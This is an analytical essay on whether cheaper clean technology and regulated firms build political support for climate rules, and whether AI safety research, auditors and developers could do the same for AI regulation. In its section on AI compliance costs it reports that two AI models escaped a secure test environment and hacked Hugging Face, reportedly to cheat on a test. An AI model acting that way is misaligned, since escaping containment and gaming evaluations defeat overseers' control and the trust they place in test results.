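Cheap technology alone adds 20 percentage points and a large industry alone adds 5. Together they add 50, so 25 of those points appear only when both are present. Dividing those 25 points between the two effects makes no sense, as in the earlier worked example, where neither change alone was enough to pass the carbon price. A study that compared only places with neither and places with both would find the 50-point difference, but could not be used to separate the effect of each from the effect of combining them.

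Germany around 2000 had a growing solar industry while the technology was still expensive. For the opposite case, researchers could look at countries such as Pakistan, which had no large panel industry of its own and imported large numbers of Chinese panels after the price had fallen. Spain in the late 2010s comes close, because cheap panels arrived after much of its earlier solar industry had gone. But importing panels soon creates work for installers, who can lobby too, so researchers would need to measure clean energy jobs and lobbying budgets each year instead of just counting factories.

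Pakistan and Germany also differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, so comparing changes over time would be more convincing. When the world price of solar panels falls, sunny places gain more than cloudy ones, and the weather doesn't depend on politics. If sunny places with little clean industry then tightened their limits more than similar cloudy places, cheaper technology would be a likely reason. Researchers would have to check that the sunny places weren't changing for some other reason, such as faster economic growth.

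To isolate the interest-group effect, researchers need places where local industry changed but technology prices were the same as elsewhere. Many German solar factories closed after 2011, for example, but people in the towns that lost them could still buy the same cheap panels as people elsewhere. If the factories had created political support for climate regulation, that support should have weakened in those towns compared with similar towns that never had a factory. Party discipline might hide the effect in parliamentary votes, so a study should also look at local opinion and at what members of parliament asked ministers for.

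Any such study should measure success by how strict the policy is several years later, preferably after a change of government. Otherwise a token tax would count as a success, and so would a charge that the next prime minister abolished.

In *Which drives what?*, Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas propose using about 20 years of data to test whether climate targets, carbon prices or emissions cuts tend to change first. Their method, Granger causality, checks whether past changes in one series help predict another. It could show that emissions cuts usually come before higher carbon prices, but not whether lower costs or new lobbies explain the link.

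To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would still need process tracing of particular decisions. If a ministry raised its target soon after new cost estimates arrived, while the renewable energy lobby was asking only for higher payments, cheaper technology is the better explanation. If the estimates had not changed, and the law passed on the votes of members whose districts had gained factories, stronger interest groups are the more likely explanation.

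## Companies that support rules because rivals would pay more

A government can sometimes win business support for a rule without subsidising a new industry. When the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, two aluminium makers took opposite sides. Alcoa, which ran most of its smelters on hydropower, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Noranda, whose only smelter used electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, threatened to move to Mexico. The bill would have raised both companies' costs, but Noranda's by much more.

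### How a costly rule can increase profits

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive competitors out. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable even if the rival survives, and it requires no early losses, because a rival with higher costs soon produces less, which raises the market price. One of the paper's examples was a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors while costing the dominant company almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if it raises the price the company can charge by more than it raises the company's average cost.

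Suppose companies A and B sell the same product. The price is $90 minus $1 for each unit they sell between them, and each picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For simplicity, their only costs come from a pollution rule.

| Cost of the rule per unit | Price | A's sales | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $30 | 30 | $900 | $900 |
| $3 for A, $3 for B | $32 | 29 | $841 | $841 |
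| $3 for A, $6 for B | $33 | 30 | $900 | $729 |
| $3 for A, $12 for B | $35 | 32 | $1,024 | $529 |

In the last row, the price rises by $5 and A's cost by only $3, so A earns $2 more on each unit and also takes sales from B. The example follows a model in Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020). In a market with two companies, A gains only if the rule adds more than twice as much to B's cost per unit as to A's. If a foreign competitor that doesn't have to obey the rule also sells in that market, the rule must add more than three times as much to B's cost as to A's.

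B loses $371 in the last row, three times what A gains, so B would pay more to stop the rule than A would to pass it. A legislator who cared only about campaign money would side with B. In Kennard's model, the supporter's contributions fall to zero as the legislator's own interest in regulation disappears, while the opponent keeps paying. Companies like A can therefore help pass a rule that voters or politicians already want, but they can't get one passed without that demand.

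A subsidised solar company wants climate rules because it sells the alternative to fossil fuels. In Kennard's account, by contrast, companies in an established industry divide over rules because some have newer machinery, earlier investments in efficiency or a cleaner local electricity supply. Government help with compliance can therefore reduce support for a rule as well as opposition to it. If a subsidy cut B's cost from $12 to $6, B would have less reason to fight the rule, but A would no longer gain from it. Kennard shows that the result can be weaker regulation. Cheaper clean technology could have the same effect by removing the advantage of companies that adopted it early.

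### Who lobbied for the 2009 climate bill

To test the model, Kennard identified companies that lobbied on the 2009 bill and publicly supported it, then looked at where their competitors were located. A company was more likely to support the bill if a larger share of its competitors operated in areas that relied on coal power. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with about a 70% higher likelihood of support, although few companies lobbied for the bill. Whether the company itself was in such an area made no significant difference. These are correlations, but the lack of an effect from a company's own location is hard to explain if companies considered only their own costs.

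Manufacturers' share prices showed a similar division after the House vote, falling on average but rising for a minority of companies in many industries. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) proposed that the companies with the lowest and highest emissions spend the most on climate lobbying. The bill never passed the Senate, so neither investors nor companies found out whether they had judged its effects correctly.

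### DuPont and the ozone treaty

In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but lobbied against immediate limits. The United States banned most CFC aerosols anyway, but European governments did not, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

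According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete. DuPont stopped funding this research in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. The substitutes it later sold included HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer, and HCFCs, which damage it less than CFCs do.

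British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1986 DuPont said it supported international limits on CFCs. It backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required production to fall by half. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

DuPont officials said the science had persuaded them, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The science doesn't explain the change in 1986, which came before the strongest evidence. In 1987 DuPont's representatives were still telling Congress that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

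Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit, but also consider the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation important. CFCs earned little by the 1980s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not object much, because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* also argues that progress on substitutes made the treaty easier to reach. Kelsey (2014), in *The Green Spiral*, considers regulation more important, because companies shelved their substitutes when regulatory pressure eased and began building factories only after the treaty.

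Expected regulation explains the timing of DuPont's support for CFC limits better than profit does. CFCs had been a poor business for years, and DuPont had known about substitutes since the 1970s, but it didn't ask for limits until it expected strict American ones. Profit is a better explanation for which limits it wanted. A treaty would also bind its European competitors, and DuPont made sure that American negotiators would not let those competitors gain an advantage. It also wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while US regulators wanted them replaced in 10.

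### The green spiral

Kelsey argues that the treaty then changed what the companies wanted. In this "green spiral", companies that had invested to meet a modest rule had reason to accept or demand a stricter one, and the stricter rule led to more investment.

| Treaty meeting | What companies had done beforehand | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Researched substitutes but built no large factories | Halve CFC production over about a decade |
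| London, 1990 | DuPont and Britain's ICI were building HFC factories; France's Atochem was moving slowly | End CFC production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Nearly all the large producers had built factories for substitutes | End CFC production by 1996 and begin to limit HCFCs |

By the London meeting, DuPont had spent nearly $250 million developing substitutes. Companies with new factories needed customers to give up CFCs, and in 1992 a DuPont official said that a faster phase-out would increase demand for the substitutes.

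The science was also becoming clearer, which could explain why the treaty became stricter, but not why governments with the same evidence changed their positions at different times. Britain opposed strict limits at Montreal and supported them in London, after ICI had invested. France still resisted in London and stopped only once Atochem had invested too. Germany is an exception. It supported strict limits from 1986 because of its strong environmental movement, while its main CFC producer was still lobbying for weak ones.

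In the ozone case, as in the EU carbon market, the green spiral began with a weak regulation rather than a subsidy. Kelsey believes that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was too weak to start a similar cycle between countries. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that climate policy can repeat the ozone treaty's success. Fewer than six large producers stood to gain from replacing CFCs, and the costs were spread thinly over everyone who bought a refrigerator, whereas the costs of limiting carbon are concentrated.

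### Do state rules create national supporters?

Xcel, the Colorado utility, opposed the renewable energy quota that the state's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the quota was harder on its main competitors, which ran older gas plants. Three years later it joined the campaign for a stricter quota. Kennard uses the case as an example of a company supporting a rule that raises its rivals' costs, but most American utilities face little competition from other states and can pass their costs on to customers.

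Meckling and Trachtman (2023), in *The home state effect*, examined whether strict state rules lead utilities to support national ones. They studied how 159 large utilities responded to the lawsuit over the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 federal rule to limit carbon emissions from existing power stations. Twenty-six joined the case against the plan, 13 defended it, and 120 stayed out. The defenders included PG&E, which had also opposed Proposition 23 in California.

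| Clean energy policy in the utility's states | Opposed the plan | Supported the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 27% | 4% |
| Stronger half | 5% | 13% |

State rules could lead utilities to support a national rule, because a utility that has already built wind farms to meet a state quota would pay little extra. But a utility may instead copy its state government's position, because state regulators decide how much it can charge. In the lawsuit, a state's policies predicted a utility's position better than the state's politics did, although the result was less certain after Meckling and Trachtman adjusted for differences such as income and electricity prices.

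They found less evidence that absorbed costs mattered when they looked at which utilities belonged to national groups that lobbied for or against climate policy. A state's Democratic vote share predicted membership, but after they controlled for politics, the strength of its energy policies did not. They suggest that utilities could estimate what the Clean Power Plan would cost them, but had to guess about future laws and so followed their states' politics. Their 11 interviews, mostly with people who worked for or represented utilities, gave evidence of both motives.

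State rules seem to have reduced opposition more than they created support. Even in the half with stronger policies, more than four-fifths of the utilities took no side in the lawsuit. The Supreme Court blocked the plan before it took effect.

### Tesla and emission credits

The electric carmaker Tesla had a more direct interest in federal rules because its competitors bought credits from it to comply. Under the vehicle standards, the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars had to stay below a limit, and a company that beat the limit earned credits it could sell. Suppose the limit is 150 grams per mile, and an electric carmaker sells 500,000 cars that count as emitting zero. It earns 150 credits per car, or 75 million in total, which is exactly what a rival needs if it sells 2.5 million cars averaging 180 grams. At $10 a credit, the rival pays $300 for each car it sells, and the electric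 carmaker receives $1,500 for each of its own.

Tesla reported about $2.8 billion in revenue from regulatory credits worldwide in 2024. It also benefited from tax credits for electric car buyers, so it partly fit the sequencing argument's description of a subsidised company.

In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal its vehicle standards and their legal basis, a 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Tesla objected, saying the rules had provided "a stable regulatory platform" for its investments, according to Axios' *Tesla urges EPA not to smash foundation for climate rules* (2025). The association for nearly every other major carmaker asked the EPA to roll back the standards, which it called "simply not achievable" (Transport Topics' *Tesla Urges US to Keep Emissions Rules Meant to Boost EVs*).

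The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026. Congress had already removed the fines for missing a separate fuel economy standard, which gave carmakers less reason to buy credits. As Kennard's model predicts, a company that gained from the rules could do little against a government that saw no value in them. Tesla's interest in the rules also depended on its rivals selling too few electric cars to comply without buying credits.

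### Rules that suit the companies behind them

A company that supports one rule because it can comply cheaply has no reason to want another that it would struggle to meet. DuPont urged the American government to end CFC production sooner, but fought limits on the HCFCs it planned to sell as replacements. Carmakers and steelmakers increasingly accept climate targets in return for public money, but Kupzok and Nahm (2024), in *The Decarbonization Bargain*, think they will probably still oppose a carbon price.

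Established companies may also favour rules that keep new competitors out. An inspection that costs $1 million a year adds $1 per unit for a company that sells a million units and $20 for one that sells 50,000. Small CFC producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most from the ozone treaty because they could not make the complex substitutes.

This objection is an example of a broader concern about regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it should control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and critics say the same of AI developers that ask for it. The risk is greatest when a rule requires a technology that only the rule's supporters own. A limit on emissions, by contrast, allows a newcomer to comply with a better method.

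The reply is that a company's motive doesn't determine whether a rule is good. Salop and Scheffman counted only customers and companies when they concluded that raising costs usually makes society worse off. In the last row of the earlier example, customers lose about $288 and the two companies together lose $247, so the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than about $535 of pollution damage, even though A supports it only for the money.

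Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for such alliances of "the green and the greedy". In the ozone case, DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the company's windfall profits on CFCs and restricted HCFCs, and electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that didn't use DuPont's chemicals. The ozone treaty became much stricter than the one DuPont first supported, and the ozone layer is recovering. But the HFCs that replaced many CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments did not agree to phase them down under the treaty until 2016.

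## Could progress in AI safety create supporters of AI regulation?

The same reasoning could apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, charities and AI companies pay for safety research, which develops ways to test AI models for dangerous abilities, monitor what they do and train them to behave as intended. If this research works like a solar subsidy, it could make strict rules cheaper to follow and help create a industry of auditors and insurers that profits from those rules. It could also give the most careful developers a reason to want rules that their rivals would struggle to meet.

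AI law is too new to show whether any of this happens. California's governor signed SB 53, an early law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, in September 2025, and Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. The analogy with climate policy is therefore untested, but companies' actions in 2025 and 2026 provide some early evidence.

### Cheaper compliance

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing the risk of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a safety report on each new model. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

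The largest companies already did much of this. Senator Scott Wiener's office, which promoted SB 53, said the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, endorsed the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and its main competitors already followed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, published a document matching its existing safety practices to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus on rules of this kind is emerging.

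This looks like the cost effect, because a law that requires tests and procedures costs companies little if they have already developed them. But legislators had also weakened SB 53 to satisfy opponents, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A law that requires little more than companies already do can pass even if safety research has made no progress.

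OpenAI's change of position is more informative, because it involved a stricter rule. In August 2025 the company lobbied against SB 53. It warned of a "patchwork of state rules" (OpenAI, 2025), and in a letter to the governor, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), it asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks instead. A year later OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to improve their cybersecurity.

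However, cheaper methods do not explain the timing. A month before the request, two OpenAI models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on a test. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In another post, it described expanding its monitoring of models in training, which is close to what it wanted the law to require. OpenAI therefore asked for the rule when compliance was expensive but it had already begun paying for it. Chemical companies were in a similar position when they accepted a faster end to CFCs after building factories for substitutes.

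Better safety methods could still make the next rule easier to pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and that monitoring its models properly takes 5% of this. A law requiring the monitoring would cost it $500 million a year. If new methods could do the same job with 0.5%, the cost would fall to $50 million, and the developer would have less reason to fight the law. But a lower cost only weakens opposition, and someone else must still want the rule enough to campaign for it.

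### Auditors in search of customers

Companies that sell safety tests would gain customers if the law required testing, much as wind companies gained from renewable quotas. But for now, audits of frontier models have few potential customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and notes that one proposed framework would require creating a private auditing industry from scratch. If each developer paid $20 million a year for audits, auditors would earn about $100 million a year in total. By comparison, AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

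Legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have created legally required work for this industry. The bill's registered supporters included trade unions, children's charities, AI safety groups and a few small technology companies, but apparently no insurer or large accounting firm. Their absence is weak evidence about what auditors wanted, because in 2025 auditors had almost no business with frontier AI developers to protect, and the audits would not have started for another five years.

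AI auditors may now gain customers without a law requiring audits. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire, by the end of the month, an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The agreement implements an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes as nonbinding. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the White House presented the task force as a way to prevent overregulation, not as a first step toward strict regulation.

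Like Germany's 20-year feed-in tariff, the accord creates demand for a young industry. But it gives auditors much less security, because it doesn't require AI companies to keep their auditors. Auditors therefore have a strong reason to ask Congress to make audits compulsory. They also have a reason to keep quiet, because they have only six customers and can't risk offending one.

So far, advocacy groups have made most of the arguments for compulsory audits. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. One signatory, FAR.AI, does AI safety research. Fathom, which promotes private verification of AI, praised an earlier version of the federal FRONTIER Act bill and called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

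### Which rules auditors and insurers would want

An auditing industry would not necessarily support the strictest rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How strict it is |
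|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but it would have public officials do the testing, so private auditors would gain more from either of the other two. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are so few developers. If private auditors became influential before government testing was in place, they might oppose it, just as a solar company may prefer another subsidy to a carbon price.

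Companies also pay for their own audits, so a strict auditor risks losing business to a lenient one. In 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would let auditors certify themselves. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required auditors to have a licence and meet set standards. If the government could withdraw licences, auditors would risk losing theirs by being lenient, and careful auditors would have a reason to defend the licensing system against cheaper competitors.

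Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay when something goes wrong. But a developer needs insurance only for damage it is legally responsible for. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage and would be liable for all of it, its expected loss is $100 million a year. A test that halved the risk would save its insurer $50 million a year on average, but it would save the insurer nothing if the developer were not liable.

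The Institute for Security and Technology says liability is the hardest part to pin down in the framework it reviewed. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A large insurance market might therefore develop only after a strict law passes, too late to help pass it. Insurers could also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI, without lobbying for safety rules.

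### What the developers supported

A developer that already spends heavily on safety could gain from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. This strategy of raising rivals' costs helps to explain DuPont's support for limits on CFCs. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because it presents itself as unusually cautious. It was the only frontier developer among SB 53's registered supporters, and it warned in its letter that without the law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

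If Anthropic and its rivals all publish safety plans already, a law requiring the plans would cost each of them very little when it passed. But the law would still benefit Anthropic if a rival later wanted to stop publishing, because the rival could not save money that Anthropic was still spending.

OpenAI's request in August 2026 might have a larger effect on competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the new requirements could become a "moat" protecting established developers if California eventually applied them to smaller ones, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told the governor that large firms could absorb the costs of regulation but young companies often could not.

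Meta has backed lighter rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes Meta, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, but not Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz's plan would let developers test and launch products without what the committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework* calls "outdated or inflexible federal rules". Google and Meta both signed the White House accord, but its measures are voluntary.

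The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft appeared in the first week of December, so developers had only days to respond. Their position on the revised FRONTIER Act may depend on what it does to state laws. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, describes an earlier, bipartisan version that would have replaced state laws on frontier AI. The technology association TechNet called the proposal that preceded that version "a constructive starting point". The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.

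State laws may therefore have done more than safety research to make companies want a federal law. A developer facing different rules in California, New York and Illinois has good reason to prefer a single national rule, though also reason to want that rule to be weak.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The company responds that the rules it supports spare small competitors. When it endorsed SB 53, it welcomed the exemptions for start-ups, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or even be accused of it.

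The dispute over SB 53 mostly supports this defence. The objection to exempting small developers came from the bill's critics, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. They argued that a small company could also build a dangerous model and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, so the law is a poor way to burden large rivals.

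Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, is harder to defend. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm from releasing the model. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks.

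These provisions do not look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. A company trying to do that would want standards that it could meet and its rivals could not. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. But Anthropic (2026) had said in July that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. After the leak, its head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

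The draft could also have prevented sequencing. It would have replaced state safety laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so stricter rules would have required winning another vote in Congress. Support from a cautious developer can therefore produce an early law that makes a stricter one harder to adopt.

### Campaign money on both sides

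Supporters of AI rules had more election money than supporters of solar power usually have. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) examines super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they act independently of candidates. By 6 November 2026, AI-focused super PACs favouring stricter rules had spent $44.4 million, and those favouring lighter rules had spent $27.9 million.

Most of the money for lighter rules came through a network called Leading the Future. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, who together gave $25 million. The network planned to spend $125 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), but finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. OpenAI asked California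 for stronger safeguards in the same election season that its president funded opponents of stricter state rules.

The main network on the other side, Public First, includes a nonprofit that had raised more than $80 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million on condition that it not use the money to influence elections. Amodei separately gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the party primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law as a state legislator.

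Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage cautions that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, which makes it hard to tell what effect the money had.

These donations are only partly evidence that safety work creates its own supporters. Anthropic makes money by selling AI, and its donations depend on the views of one company's leaders. Other groups calling for rules drew support from teachers' unions, Democratic donors and employees of AI companies. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Sledge links public anger to data centres and the threat to jobs, which better safety techniques do little to address.

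Public demand for AI regulation helps companies that want rules, and carbon pricing usually lacked such demand. But if voters would have demanded a rule even without safety research, its later passage would be poor evidence that the research had created its supporters.

### How AI safety differs from clean technology

Solar companies could lobby against coal companies because they were separate businesses. But AI developers do much of the research on making their own models safe, and a safety team can't campaign against its employer. Its staff can donate or speak out as individuals, as some AI employees did in 2026, but the company decides which bills to support. AI developers are more like a utility that owns both coal plants and wind farms. Such utilities sometimes changed sides on climate policy, so progress in AI safety could still create supporters of regulation, but the effect is weaker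 than it would be if safety research were a separate business.

A solar plant takes sales from coal plants, so its success weakens the opponents of climate regulation. A safer AI model, by contrast, is usually a better version of the product its developer already sells. Safety research can make that product more useful, which gives the developer more money to lobby against rules. But most AI safety rules don't require a whole industry to close, so AI companies should find a testing requirement easier to accept than coal companies found an end to coal. The exception is a rule that limits how fast AI abilities can grow, which would threaten the business of every leading developer.

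Safety methods can spread faster than solar panels because they are mostly knowledge. Once a developer publishes a cheaper way to monitor models, competitors can adopt it without building a factory, which could make strict rules affordable in many countries at once. Publication also removes the developer's cost advantage, so competitors have less reason to oppose a strict rule. But the developer has less to gain from the rule too, and it might otherwise have been the rule's strongest business supporter.

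There are only about five frontier developers, so the politics could shift if one or two changed their minds, as happened with the few large producers of CFCs. Customers also don't pay a visible surcharge for AI safety, so there is less risk of the kind of anger over electricity bills that hurt renewable energy in Ontario. But with so few developers, the market for auditors is small, and proposed legislation can lose much of its support if one developer changes strategy.

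When safety measures prevent accidents, opponents can cite the lack of accidents as evidence that rules are unnecessary. Voters are also unlikely to give anyone credit for preventing an accident, since they did not credit Biden even for factories they could see. In 2026, support for AI rules grew after failures and alarming discoveries. The groups that wrote to Senate leaders cited that summer's incidents, and OpenAI changed its position after its models hacked Hugging Face. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities to find and exploit software flaws.

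Research that detects danger may affect politics differently from research that prevents it. If a better test reveals that a model can break into computer systems, legislators have a reason to act. They may worry less if a better training method stops the model from trying. Governments that want safety research to build support for regulation would have to fund testing and make sure that companies publish the results. They would still need prevention methods to make the resulting rules affordable to comply with.

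Time may be the most serious difference. Countries adopted carbon prices an average of about 5 to 18 years after their earlier climate policies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2026 that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. On Clark's timetable, waiting for auditors or safety-minded companies to gain influence would make little sense.

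AI politics has also moved much faster than climate politics. OpenAI went from opposing SB 53 to asking for a stronger version in about a year, and Public First built a large campaign in even less time. Neither change depended on a mature safety industry. If voters' worries have already weakened the main barrier, legislators may do better to pass a strict law while they can than to wait for more supporters.

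### What would count for or against the mechanism

The audits due under the White House accord are an early chance to look for an interest-group effect. The table lists some observations that would help decide whether this effect and the other parts of the mechanism work for AI.

| What to watch | Evidence for the mechanism | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors hired under the accord | They lobby for compulsory audits and strict licensing | They defend self-certification or oppose government testing |
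| A safety method becomes much cheaper | Former opponents accept a law that requires it | Companies say their voluntary use makes a law unnecessary |
| Insurers | They support legal liability and demand safety tests | They exclude AI damage from their policies |
| A developer gets ahead on safety | It backs demanding standards, including ones that bind itself | It backs weak federal rules that replace state laws |
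| A long period without serious incidents | Companies keep supporting stricter rules | Their support disappears |

The last observation would be especially useful because the incidents of 2026 could explain most of the recent support for regulation. If companies asked for stricter rules after a year without major incidents in which monitoring had become cheaper, fear of another scandal would be a less likely reason. There are too few developers for a statistical test to be conclusive, so researchers would have to compare lobbying records and successive drafts of bills with the dates when each company adopted a safety method.

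California could provide a fairly clear test. Legislators removed an independent audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025 because of opposition, so the barrier is documented and several of the opponents are known. If the state now restores the requirement, researchers can check whether those opponents changed their minds after audits became cheaper, whether auditors lobbied for the change, or whether legislators were responding to another accident.
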